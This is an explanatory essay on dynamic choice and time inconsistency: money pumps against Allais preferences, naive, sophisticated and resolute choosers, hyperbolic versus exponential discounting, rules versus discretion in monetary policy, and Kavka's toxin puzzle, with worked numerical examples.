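People can be naive, sophisticated or resolute in dealing with a future change of mind. A naive chooser adopts the plan he likes best and ignores the possibility that he will depart from it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will do later and adopts the best plan that he would actually carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan he likes best and carries it out, even if he would choose differently when facing the later choice afresh. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* credits the economist Robert Strotz with describing the first two types in 1956 and the philosopher Edward McClennen with later developing the third.

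| Chooser | Before noon | If the game continues | Fees | Gamble he ends up playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Moves the switch to X | Moves it back to Y | 2 cents, or 1 if the game ends at noon | D |
| Sophisticated | Leaves it at Y | Leaves it at Y | None | D |
| Resolute | Moves it to X | Leaves it at X | 1 cent | C |

The sophisticated chooser keeps his pennies because he foresees that he would only move the switch back. But he has to settle for D when he would rather play C. If the host offered to lock the switch at X, he would pay her to do it, as Ulysses had himself bound to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Yudkowsky notes that, for such reasons, sophisticated choosers tend to do worse than agents whose preferences never reverse.

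With a small change to the game, even the sophisticated chooser pays for something he could have had for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends expected utility theory with money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but leave it with less than it could have kept. One of these pumps fits this game. The switch starts at X, and the player can move it for free after noon, but before then the host offers to lock it at X for a penny. The sophisticated chooser knows that without the lock he will move the switch to Y and end up with D. He prefers C less a penny, so he buys the lock. He could have played C for free by refusing the lock and leaving the switch alone.

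One could reply that he never had this option, because he couldn't count on himself to leave the switch alone. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers a similar objection by pointing out that only the agent's own preferences prevent him from taking the option. Buying the lock may well be sensible for someone with those preferences, but the argument is directed against the preferences themselves.

This pump works only on a player who would choose B over A if he could have either outright. Allais's own gambles don't include that choice. In the usual dollar version, people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

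Gustafsson's more elaborate pump starts with the toss of a fair coin. On heads, the player holds the 11% chance of $1 million, and the host offers to exchange it for the 10% chance of $5 million. On tails, he holds the mixed gamble, and she offers him the certain million. Each exchange costs two cents, and he would accept either one. But before the toss, his overall chances are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing, whether or not he plans to make the exchanges. He can therefore see that he will spend two cents without improving his chances. If the host offers to cancel both exchanges for one cent, he will pay it, although he could have kept his original chances for free by refusing every offer.

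### Hammond's argument from consequentialism

In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa illustrated the conflict with two questions about drawing balls from an urn, which also apply to the dice. If the game continues, should the player's choice between $2,400 and gamble A depend on what he would have won if the die had shown more than 34? And if he had to announce his choice at 11:55, should it differ from the choice he would make at 12:05? Anyone who answers no to both has to choose between C and D in the same way as between A and B.

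The economist Peter Hammond turned this into a general argument in the late 1980s. His principle, consequentialism, is that an agent should value acts only by their consequences. An agent partway through a decision tree (a diagram of possible sequences of choices and chance events) should therefore consider only what can still happen. In the game with the switch, the argument uses three conditions.

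1. Separability: at 12:05 the player chooses as he would if someone offered him A or B outright, without any history. He therefore chooses Y.

2. Dynamic consistency: before noon he plans to do what he will in fact choose at 12:05. He therefore plans on Y.

3. Reduction: he ranks plans only by the prizes they may bring and the probabilities of those prizes. Planning on Y gives the same chances as D, and planning on X gives the same chances as C, so he must prefer D to C.

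None of these steps depends on the sums of money, so they lead to independence for gambles in general. Hammond also derived the axiom that the agent can rank all its options in a single order. Expected utility theory then follows if we add continuity, which requires roughly that a tiny change in probabilities never overturns a preference. Etchart (2002) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern choices an agent makes before any uncertainty is resolved, so by themselves they don't settle what the player should do at 12:05. Hammond's conditions connect those earlier choices to the one at 12:05. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, lists difficulties with sequential choice among the main challenges to theories that depart from expected utility.

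Someone who prefers B to A and C to D must violate at least one of the three conditions, and as Lotito explains, each kind of chooser violates a different one. The naive chooser violates dynamic consistency. The sophisticated chooser violates reduction, because he ranks C above D in a single choice but chooses the plan equivalent to D in two stages. The resolute chooser violates separability, because he leaves the switch at X although he would choose B over A if offered them outright. An expected utility maximizer satisfies all three conditions, so he never wants to move the switch twice. The sophisticated and resolute choosers also carry out their plans, but only by violating reduction or separability.

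The forum post *Why you must maximize expected utility*, prompted by the penny game, considers whether an agent could violate independence only where nobody can exploit it, though the writer eventually decided against the idea. Such an agent might prefer C to D in a single choice but leave the switch at Y in the game. Like the sophisticated chooser, it would give up reduction, treating the same chances of the same prizes differently depending on how the host divided them into stages.

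### Risks that the agent has already run

The economist Mark Machina gave up separability instead. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he accepted that the risk at noon is over by 12:05, but denied that this makes it irrelevant. In his view, the player has "borne" the risk, and it may still affect how the player ranks the remaining options. To choose at 12:05, the player puts the 66% chance of nothing back into his calculation and applies his original preferences to the whole gamble. He then compares C with D again, so he leaves the switch at X.

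The player who deducts a tenth did run a risk of winning nothing, so at 12:05 he would make the same deduction for both positions of the switch. X is still worth $742.50 to him and Y $734.40. Because his preference hasn't changed, he doesn't have to resist a second move, and he pays only for the first.

In Machina's example of a risk that still matters, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. Abigail wins the toss. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would face the same choice as before and want to toss again. Instead she gives Abigail the treat, and most people would surely think this reasonable, since Benjamin has had his chance.

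Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one. Once the outcomes include this difference, the mother can consider only what lies ahead and still keep to her plan. This is a good reply because fairness is a sensible thing to care about, and whether a fair toss has already happened affects what is fair. The player with the switch has no similar concern if he wants only money, since winning nothing is the same to him whatever risks he ran beforehand. Machina's proposal requires those past risks to affect how he ranks gambles without affecting how much he likes any outcome, which is coherent but much harder to explain than the mother's behaviour.

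Another difficulty is that the proposal makes dynamic consistency automatic. As *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* describes the proposal, the agent's later preferences are its earlier ones conditioned on the risk it has borne, so the two always agree. Someone could rank gambles by a silly rule and still carry out every plan by applying the rule to the whole original gamble each time he had to choose. Dynamic consistency would then no longer be evidence of whether his preferences were reasonable.

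McClennen defended resoluteness on practical grounds in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. The resolute player gets to play C for a penny, while the sophisticated player has to accept D or pay for a lock. Both began with the same preferences, and the resolute player did better by them. He also doesn't have to convince anyone that he will keep his resolution, because the host doesn't respond to it. If we judge ways of choosing by how well they serve the chooser's ends, this is a strong point in favour of resoluteness. Yudkowsky agrees that resolute choosers have this advantage, but thinks it is even better to use a decision procedure that gives the same answer at any time, so that no resolve is needed.

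### Gustafsson's objections to resoluteness

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice loses its appeal once someone spells out how it is supposed to work. He distinguishes six versions and finds all of them implausible as replies to money pumps.

In the simplest version, the player leaves the switch at X at 12:05 because that was the plan, even though, all things considered, he would then prefer to move it. Before noon he had a reason to adopt the plan, since it gave him C instead of D. By 12:05 the plan gives him A when he would rather have B, so it no longer serves his ends.

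The player might instead revise his preferences when he adopts the plan, so that he prefers A at 12:05. Gustafsson considers this a victory for the money-pump argument. If people can avoid exploitation only by giving up certain preferences, that suggests something was wrong with those preferences. Adopting the plan might also make the player unable to move the switch. But people can usually break their plans, and a real constraint would be an extra option that the original game didn't include. The host could charge for it, just as she charged for the lock.

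The player may also care whether he sticks to his plans, or whether he has let someone turn him into a money pump. Gustafsson asks why the player should care about these things for their own sake. An earlier decision to do something doesn't by itself give him a reason to do it now. Any opportunity he has missed is a sunk cost, a loss he can't recover whatever he does next.

These objections seem strong against someone who forces himself to leave the switch at X, but weaker against Machina's player. Gustafsson classes Machina's proposal with the versions on which the agent cares about its past choices, but the player who deducts a tenth needn't care about plans. He wants money, he has a rule for ranking gambles, and at 12:05 X ranks higher by that rule. To show that he is making a mistake, Gustafsson has to insist that the rule apply only to what lies ahead.

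### What the argument takes for granted

*Money-Pump Arguments* includes this requirement as an explicit assumption, Decision-Tree Separability. Under this assumption, whether it is rational to choose an option does not depend on any part of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. Machina had already objected to such assumptions. In a passage quoted in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), he described consequentialism as essentially a dynamic version of the "very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject". If he is right, Hammond's argument assumes what it is supposed to prove.

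That seems too harsh. Independence concerns a choice the player makes while he may still lose everything at noon, whereas separability concerns a choice he makes after that danger has passed. Naive and sophisticated choosers accept separability and reject independence, so the two principles are not the same. The argument has force against these choosers because they agree that the danger at noon no longer matters at 12:05, and it shows them what they must give up to rank C above D beforehand.

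But the pumps don't work against a player who rejects separability, because he turns down the trades that would have cost him money. The only remaining argument for separability is the intuition behind it. Suppose a second player arrives at 12:05 and is simply offered a choice between A and B. He and the first player face the same prizes with the same probabilities, and both want only money. It is hard to believe that one should choose A and the other B because one of them was in danger of losing at noon. I think this intuition is a good reason to accept separability for such players, and it doesn't depend on the money pumps.

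Even with separability, the game with the switch is not enough to establish expected utility theory. It catches a player who strictly prefers B to A and C to D. A player who prefers B to A but is indifferent between C and D also violates the theory, and he is harder to catch. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson argues that defending different versions of independence requires different assumptions. In his later book, he defends the version he needs by assuming, among other things, that the player can compare any two gambles and that the player's preferences are transitive, meaning that if he prefers one option to a second and the second to a third, he also prefers the first to the third.

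In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz raises a different worry, about whether money pumps can support expected utility as a rule for every agent, whatever it cares about. The axioms compare all sorts of gambles over the same outcomes, and the pumps need the same outcome to appear at several places in a tree. But if Machina's mother cares about fairness, one of her outcomes is that Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss. That outcome cannot occur without a toss, so some of the gambles the argument needs may be impossible.

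Schwarz suggests testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about having as much money as possible. If a rule leads this agent into avoidable losses, it is a bad rule for the agent and presumably not the right rule for anyone else. However, he suspects that an agent could value every dollar equally and satisfy the axioms without maximizing expected dollars. For example, it could rank gambles by the expected square root of its winnings. No money pump of this kind would work on such an agent, even though the agent would not be maximizing the expected value of what it cares about.

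Schwarz therefore proposes to assume only that the agent prefers more money to less, and to treat the utilities that fit its choices among gambles as its real ones. This would support expected utility for gambles over money. To extend it to every other decision, he argues that expected utility is plausibly the simplest general rule that passes the test. His proposal avoids the problem of impossible gambles, but it still relies on the standard pumps, which a resolute agent who prefers more money to less can escape.

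More recent online essays have returned to these assumptions. *On The Independence Axiom* focuses on independence and treats the other three axioms of expected utility theory as relatively uncontroversial. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a response to Gustafsson's book, objects that his whole chain of arguments depends on Decision-Tree Separability. Updateless agents reject that principle because they follow the strategy that was best before any evidence came in. An updateless agent with Allais's preferences would move the switch to X before noon and leave it there. Those who recommend updateless choice for other reasons may still think this agent should rank gambles by expected utility, but they cannot use Gustafsson's money pumps to show it.

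## A savings plan that the saver later wants to change

The player with the switch changed his mind because of how he ranked risks, but a person can also abandon a plan when nothing is uncertain. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considered a person who chooses the best spending plan she can find and can reconsider it later. He assumed that her means and desires turn out exactly as she expected. He found that she will still generally abandon the plan if the weight she gives to a future pleasure depends on how far away it is.

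Suppose a savings account lets its owner withdraw $100 on day 30, or leave the money for one more day and withdraw $110. She values a sum of money by this formula:

value = amount / (1 + 0.25 × days of delay)

Economists call a formula of this shape hyperbolic discounting.

| The saver's valuation on | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100 / 8.5 = 11.76 | 110 / 8.75 = 12.57 |
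| Day 24 | 100 / 2.5 = 40 | 110 / 2.75 = 40 |
| Day 30 | 100 | 110 / 1.25 = 88 |

On day 0 she plans to wait for the $110. By day 24 she is indifferent, and on day 30 she withdraws the $100. According to *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), many people reverse their preference between these two payments in this way.

The reversal can cost her money. Suppose the account will pay $100 on day 30 unless she pays a banker to change the arrangement. On day 0 she will give him 80 cents to change the payment to $110 on day 31, since by her formula the change is worth 81 cents. On day 30 she will give him $11 to change it back, because she now prefers $89 that day to $110 the next. She ends up with $88.20, when she could have had $100 by doing nothing. She would refuse the first trade if she foresaw the second.

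### Why exponential discounting never reverses

An exponential discounter multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor for each day of delay. If that factor is d, on day 0 she compares 100 × d³⁰ with 110 × d³¹. Dividing both by d³⁰ leaves 100 and 110 × d, which is the comparison she will make on day 30. She chooses the $100 if d is below about 0.91 and the $110 if it is higher, whichever day she decides.

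The hyperbolic saver's discount factor between one day and the next depends on how far away those days are. On day 0 she gives day 31 about 97% of the weight of day 30, which is enough to make her plan to wait. On day 30 she gives day 31 only 80% of the weight of day 30, so she no longer wants to wait.

Strotz proved that exponential discounting is the only kind that avoids this problem, under the following assumptions. A person has a fixed stock to consume over some period, and she knows all the consequences of her plans. She values a plan by multiplying the utility of each date's consumption by a weight and adding up the results. The utility may depend on the calendar date, so champagne can be better on her birthday, but not on when she makes the plan. The weight depends only on how far the date is from the present.

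Write λ(s) for the weight of a date at distance s, and u′(t) for the extra utility of consuming a little more at date t. A plan that is best at time 0 satisfies

λ(t) × u′(t) = the same constant for every date t

because otherwise she could gain by moving some consumption to a date where it counted for more. If she plans again at time τ, she needs λ(t − τ) × u′(t) to be constant instead. The old plan can satisfy both conditions only if the passage of time has multiplied the weights of all the remaining dates by the same number. For this to be true whenever she reconsiders, λ(s) has to be kˢ for some constant k, which is exponential discounting.

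The assumption that she knows the consequences is important. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) examines investors who discount exponentially but whose attitude to risk is independent of their attitude to spreading consumption over time. Such an investor replaces the uncertain consumption at each future date with the certain amount she would accept in its place, then discounts the utility of those amounts. Her preferences don't follow expected utility, so she may revise her plans as she learns how her investments have done. In the cases calibrated to data on asset prices, however, the resulting losses were small, mostly around 1% or less, and about 4% for an investor who was very willing to move consumption between dates.

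### A constant formula and a changing ranking

The saver's utility function changes over time, even though she applies the same formula every day. The utility function in the proof that planning and acting agree assigns values to complete outcomes, such as a history in which she gets $100 on day 30 or one in which she gets $110 on day 31. On day 0 she ranks the second history higher, but on day 30 she ranks the first higher, because her formula depends on the current day.

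She therefore does not meet the first condition of the proof. Yudkowsky also excluded agents like her when he set aside those that want cake "for me, now". She has inconsistent strategies, but she is not a counterexample to his claim about agents with a constant utility function.

The values an exponential discounter places on future payments also change from day to day. If her daily discount factor is 0.8, the $100 is worth about 12 cents to her on day 0 and $100 on day 30. But the values of all the later payments grow by the same factor, so her ranking of them stays the same. She would make the same choices if she always measured delays from day 0.

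Lattimore and Hutter extended Strotz's result to agents whose discounting may change as they get older. Each day, the agent has a list of weights for the days to come. They prove that the agent will keep to its plans in every possible environment if and only if each day's weights for the remaining days are a multiple of the first day's weights for those same days. Exponential discounting meets this condition, and so does any other set of weights that the agent assigns to dates and never changes. If the saver always measured delays from day 0, then on day 30 she would still use 1/8.5 for day 30 and 1/8.75 for day 31, and she would wait for the $110.

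The weights can belong to ages instead of calendar dates. All her life, someone might care twice as much about her forties as about her seventies. To be consistent, she has to compare the two decades in the same way at twenty as at thirty-five. If the weights also depend on her current age, for example because she becomes more patient as she gets older, she may well reject the plans of her youth.

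By this test, an agent that gives equal weight to every reward up to a fixed final date is consistent, but one that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is not. Lattimore and Hutter describe a case in which the second kind of agent does as badly as possible. The agent cares only about the current step and the next one. At each step it can stop and collect a reward or carry on, and the reward grows slightly with each step. At the first step it prefers to carry on and collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step it sees a slightly larger reward at the third, so it carries on again. This repeats at every step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter would eventually stop, because the increases become too small to be worth the delay.

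In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender describes the same difference using three properties of preferences. Under Stationarity, your ranking of two future rewards doesn't change if you imagine delaying both by the same amount. Under Consistency, your ranking of two rewards on fixed dates doesn't change as the dates approach. Under Invariance, your ranking depends on how far away the rewards are, not on the calendar date. Any two of these properties imply the third, which Callender credits to the economist Yoram Halevy.

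| | Stationarity | Consistency | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saver who measures delays from today | No | No | Yes |
| Saver who always measures them from day 0 | No | Yes | No |

In most experiments on discounting, researchers question people on a single occasion, so they test only Stationarity. A typical subject prefers $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefers $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. She holds both preferences at the same time, so researchers would have to ask her again in a year to find out whether she changes her mind. Callender cites a field experiment in rural Nigeria in which Janssens and colleagues questioned people twice. About 43% violated Consistency, but only about half of these also violated Stationarity. Some had unexpectedly lost income between the two occasions, which gave them a good reason to want money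 sooner.

### Binding oneself and planning around oneself

Strotz described two things that a person can do if she expects to change her mind. She can precommit, by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it, or she can plan as a sophisticated chooser does, which he called consistent planning. (His word for a naive chooser was "spendthrift".)

The saver who plans consistently knows on day 0 that she will withdraw the $100, so she values her account at 11.76. Suppose another bank offers an account that pays $105 on day 31 and allows no earlier withdrawal. It is worth 105 / 8.75 = 12 to her, so she will take it. Her old account would pay $110 on the same day if she left the money in, but she knows she would not. The new account pays $5 less than that, but it stops her from withdrawing early.

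Strotz thought Christmas clubs were popular because they let people bind themselves to save. These savings schemes paid poor interest and held people's money until December. He chose to receive his own university salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner. He found it more puzzling that people don't bind themselves more often. He reasoned that they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they will also pay to keep their options open.

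Neither method makes the saver's preferences consistent over time. With the locked account, she will still wish on day 30 that she could withdraw her money. Strotz expected this, and noted that precommitment would have no purpose if people never regretted it.

### Whether the conflict is irrational

Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person who is in conflict with herself over time, as long as she takes the conflict into account. He compared her to a family of brothers in which the eldest living brother controls the income from an estate. Each year he dies and the next eldest takes over. Each head of the family cares about all the brothers but has his own favourites, so his successor may change the allocation without making a mistake.

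Robin Hanson took a similar position in an online discussion with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory. Hanson argued that since two people can have different preferences at the same time without being irrational, one person can have different preferences at different times. He called such conflicts "unfortunate, but hardly irrational". Dai had always considered consistency over time a standard part of individual rationality.

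The discussion then turned to people who could easily bind their future selves. It would seem irrational for them to let those selves have different preferences, unless they directly objected to binding them. One reply was that a slave owner would also like to mould his slaves' preferences, and perhaps we shouldn't treat our future selves as slaves. Dai answered that concern for one's future selves doesn't justify leaving the conflict as it is. He thought there should be some compromise set of preferences that would make the present and future selves all better off if it bound them all.

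Suppose that every 30 days the saver can have $100 at once or $120 the next day. Each time she takes the $100, because the $120 is worth only $96 to her at that moment, but she would like to wait on all the later occasions. By her formula, if she adopts a rule of always waiting, she loses $4 today and gains amounts on the next four occasions that are worth about $1.95, $1.13, $0.80 and $0.61 to her today, or about $4.50 in total. She therefore prefers always waiting to never waiting whenever she has at least four more offers to come, and on each of those days she would agree to the rule.

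But if the offers eventually end, the self who faces the last one would lose 4 under the rule and gain nothing. Dai's argument works better for habits than for single decisions like the original account. There, the saver gets either the $110 that her day-0 self prefers or the $100 that her day-30 self prefers, and no compromise is better for both selves.

Hedden's work on time-slice rationality gives Hanson's side a more general defence. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) discusses a Russian nobleman invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. At twenty the nobleman is a fervent leftist, but he knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at sixty. At twenty he can sign a contract that gives $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to make the donation available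 to him then, whatever he does at the other age. Yet at both ages he would rather keep the money than make both donations, because their effects cancel out.

Hedden argues that the nobleman need not be irrational, even though he predictably does something that he disapproves of throughout his life. Much like Schwarz on the boxes and the bet, Hedden says that the nobleman is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with himself, and we don't call two prisoners irrational, individually or as a pair, for betraying each other. In Hedden's view, what a person rationally ought to do depends on the options she has now, which are only the decisions she can make now. Unless she can bind herself, she can't decide all at once on a sequence of acts that extends over forty years, so it is a mistake to call the sequence irrational.

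Hedden gives a further argument in a later paper about belief, *Time-Slice Rationality*. He imagines a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original, but we can work out what each copy ought to believe from her evidence alone. Hedden concludes that the requirements of rationality don't refer to personal identity, and that they all apply to a person at a single time.

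Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that some norms govern mental processes, which take time, and that Hedden's arguments don't apply to them. Hedden has answered that such norms may exist for reasoning, provided they derive from norms for single moments. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one norm that applies over time, that people must fill in the details of their partial plans. A reviewer of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* discusses a student who wants a degree but changes her mind every day about which subject to study. Her desires on any given day may be consistent, so Hedden seems unable to say what is wrong with her. The reviewer suspects that she may only be indecisive, and that we shouldn't count every failure to reach a goal as irrational.

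Hedden mentions another possibility, that rationality requires the ability to bind one's future choices. A nobleman who could settle his future donations at twenty, and knew he could, would never make both donations.

Hedden's view allows some criticism of the saver. If she knows on day 0 that she will withdraw the $100, and a bank offers to lock the account for free, she ought to accept, given her preferences that day. Refusing would be a mistake at a single time, so Hanson and Dai's point about cheap binding is compatible with the view that nobody has a duty to agree with her later self. If the account is open on day 30, the saver has no reason to regret having the choice and makes no mistake by taking the money.

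### Whether people ought to discount exponentially

Many economists go further than Strotz and treat exponential discounting as a requirement of rationality. Callender sets out what he considers the best argument for this, then rejects it. People who violate Consistency can be exploited, as the banker exploited the saver. People who violate Invariance seem arbitrary, because a calendar date is not in itself a reason to care more or less about what happens then. If we ought to have both properties, we ought to have Stationarity too, which implies exponential discounting given a few standard axioms.

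Callender doubts both premises. The banker could exploit the saver only because he knew when she would change her mind and what she would pay, and people rarely meet such bankers. Consistency is also a demanding requirement for anyone whose tastes or circumstances may change. We would think a man strange if he explained that he had bought a bright orange car because he would have preferred one ten years ago.

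As for Invariance, philosophers usually reply that they mean only "pure" time preference, setting aside uncertainty, ageing and everything else that happens as time passes. Callender thinks this sets aside too much. Human beings age and die, and it makes sense for them to consider this when valuing what they will have at different times. We may learn nothing about how we should discount from the preferences of an imaginary person for whom time had no such effects.

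Uncertainty can produce the saver's formula without making her change her mind. Suppose that 1 / (1 + 0.25 × days) is her probability that the bank will still be able to pay after that many days, and that she has no other reason to discount. On day 0 she plans to wait for the $110, as before. If the bank is still solvent on day 30, her probability that it will survive one more day is 8.5 / 8.75, or about 97%. Waiting then has an expected value of about $107, so she keeps to her plan. She would reverse her preference only if she ignored the evidence that the bank is sound, which its survival has given her, and restarted the formula as if day 30 were day 0.

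Exponential discounting also allows very foolish plans. Someone with a low enough discount factor can plan to spend a fortune in one weekend, stick to the plan and have nothing left on Monday. Callender adds that the spender may then regret it, since people tend to care less about pleasures once they are over, and this too is a kind of reversal that the standard theory leaves out.

These objections are strong against treating exponential discounting as the only rational way to value the future, but they are a weaker defence of the saver, because she neither learns anything unexpected nor develops new tastes between day 0 and day 30. Callender accepts that the standard argument has force in cases like hers. His example is someone who sets an alarm clock at night and can be fairly sure that she will be much the same person in the morning and will still want to earn a living.

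## A promise that others must believe

The saver abandons her plan because she comes to rank the two payments differently. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can have reason to abandon its best plan even if its aims never change and it understands the effects of everything it does. They assumed that everyone agrees on a single, fixed measure of how well society is doing. If officials always do what is best by this measure in the current situation, they will often score lower on it than if they had to follow a rule.

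This was surprising. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains that until 1977, discretion appeared to be at least as good as any rule, because officials with discretion could always choose the policy the rule would have prescribed.

That argument overlooks the people who act on their expectations of what the officials will do. In one of Kydland and Prescott's examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but once houses are there, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. People would live elsewhere if they knew the government would never build the levees. But they know it would, so they build the houses, and the government builds the levees. The outcome depends on what the government would do if there were houses, even when nobody builds any. The proof that planning and acting agree assumes, as its fifth condition, that there is no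 dependence of this kind.

*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for their Nobel prize, traces the inconsistency in this problem to the constraints the government faces, rather than to preferences that change over time, as in the problem Strotz studied.

### One loss function and three results

Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, give a version that is easy to work through. Suppose that employers and unions settle wages in January on the basis of the inflation they expect, and that a central banker sets the inflation rate, π, in June. Inflation does harm, and the harm grows faster as inflation rises. But inflation above what people expected also has benefits, such as lower unemployment.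 With simple numbers in place of their general coefficients, the banker wants to minimize

loss = ½π² − 2(π − expected π)

where π is in percentage points. Her utility is this loss with the sign reversed.

| | She chooses 0% | She chooses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| The public expects 0% | 0 | −2 |
| The public expects 2% | 4 | 2 |

By June she can no longer affect what people expected in January. A little more inflation increases her loss at the rate π through the first term and reduces it at the rate 2 through the second. These effects balance at π = 2, so she chooses 2% whatever the public expected.

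If a law commits her to zero inflation, people expect zero and the loss is 0. If she makes a non-binding promise of zero and people believe it, she breaks it in June, and the loss is −2, the best result in the table. But people who understand her position won't believe the promise. They expect 2%, she chooses 2%, and the loss is 2. Nobody is surprised, so the economy has the inflation without the lower unemployment.

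The banker ranks the four results the same way in January and June. In January she would accept an extra loss of up to 2 in exchange for a law that bound her, although in June she would like to break it. Barro and Gordon take her aims to be those of a typical citizen, who also gains from the surprise because taxes and other distortions have already made employment too low. Her wish to break the law therefore does not mean that she has strange tastes or wants to cheat the public for her own benefit. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem can arise even in a society of identical households. The banker is not shortsighted either, because she considers everything that her choice in June will affect, which does not include the expectations formed in January.

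The banker may be able to earn trust if the situation repeats every year. Barro and Gordon suppose that after a broken promise, people expect 2% for one year and then trust her again. If she breaks a promise of zero, she gains 2 this year and loses 2 next year. She cares slightly less about next year, so she breaks it. She could keep a less ambitious promise, though. Breaking a promise of p% gains her ½(2 − p)² now and costs her 2 − ½p² next year. If she gives next year's losses a weight of d, the lowest promise she will keep is

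p = 2(1 − d) / (1 + d)

which is about 0.1% if d is 0.9 and about 0.67% if d is 0.5.

Another remedy is to appoint someone with different aims. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the economist Kenneth Rogoff's proposal to put an independent central bank under a banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the new banker's formula has 2π² in place of ½π², he will choose 0.5% inflation, and people will expect it. The loss under the public's formula then falls from 2 to 0.125. New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew on this line of research when they reformed their central banks.

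### A player who wants his hands tied

McClennen invented a small game with the same difficulty, which Yudkowsky discusses. Row moves first and either trusts Column or plays safe. Column then either shares or grabs. (These names replace McClennen's letters.) In each pair of payoffs, Row's comes first.

| | Column shares | Column grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

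Whatever Row has done, Column gets one more by grabbing. Row foresees this and plays safe, so each of them gets 2. Both would prefer that Row trust and Column share, which would give Row 4 and Column 3. Unlike a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, Row has no incentive to betray a partner who shares, since Row gets 4 by trusting him and 3 by playing safe. McClennen concluded that Column's own way of choosing causes his problem. If Column could give up 0.2 for a device that visibly prevented him from grabbing, he would end up with 2.8 instead of 2.

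Yudkowsky sets out how a causal decision theorist would defend Column's consistency in buying a device that makes him share when he would otherwise grab. If Row trusts him, Column prefers grabbing to sharing the whole time, even while he is paying for the device. He is paying to change what Row does, whereas Ulysses was protecting himself against a change of mind. A visible early commitment makes Column share and also makes Row trust him, but if Column decides to share only after Row has moved, he gives up a point. Since the two decisions have different effects, Column can consistently want to make one and not the other.

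A private resolution is enough for the player with the switch, but it would not help Column. If Column privately resolves to share, Row still plays safe, and Column gets 1, his worst result. Yudkowsky notes that Column would do better to commit to sharing if Row trusts him and not otherwise. Column would then get 2 if Row played safe, and Row would have more to gain from trusting him, since Row would now get 2 instead of 3 by playing safe.

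So Column doesn't have inconsistent strategies in either case. If he buys the device, he has no choice left at his turn, so his strategies can't conflict over it. If he can only make a private resolution, he has no reason to make one, even in advance.

Yudkowsky proposes that an agent's need to commit himself reveals inconsistency if performing a given act gets him the same outcome no matter when he decided on it. Column's need to commit does not reveal inconsistency by this test, because Row has no way in the game to detect a decision that Column has not yet made or has kept to himself. The result for the banker depends on how people form their expectations. In Barro and Gordon's model, the public works out which inflation rate will be best for her in June. Even if she had secretly resolved on zero, people would still expect 2%, and the loss would be 4, so she needs the law. But if people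 could somehow tell what she was going to do, as the predictor in Newcomb's Problem can, choosing zero in June would give a loss of 0 with or without a law. A banker who still needed the law in that case would be inconsistent by Yudkowsky's test.

### A million dollars for an intention

The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case in which someone else can see an agent's plan but the plan does not bind the agent. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), a billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. If you do, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you can keep it without drinking.

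The million dollars is hard to win, even though most people would gladly suffer a day's illness for it. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you expect to leave the vial alone, you don't now intend to drink it. Planning to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow fails too, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract also rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or signing away your fortune if you fail to drink.

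Kavka concluded that we can't intend whatever we like, any more than we can believe whatever we like. He thought an intention was a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, rather than an inner command that you could simply issue at midnight. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. He made an exception for people who take pride in never breaking a promise to themselves. For them, drinking the toxin would have a value of its own, so they would have a different utility function. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* also argues that ordinary agents cannot win the prize.

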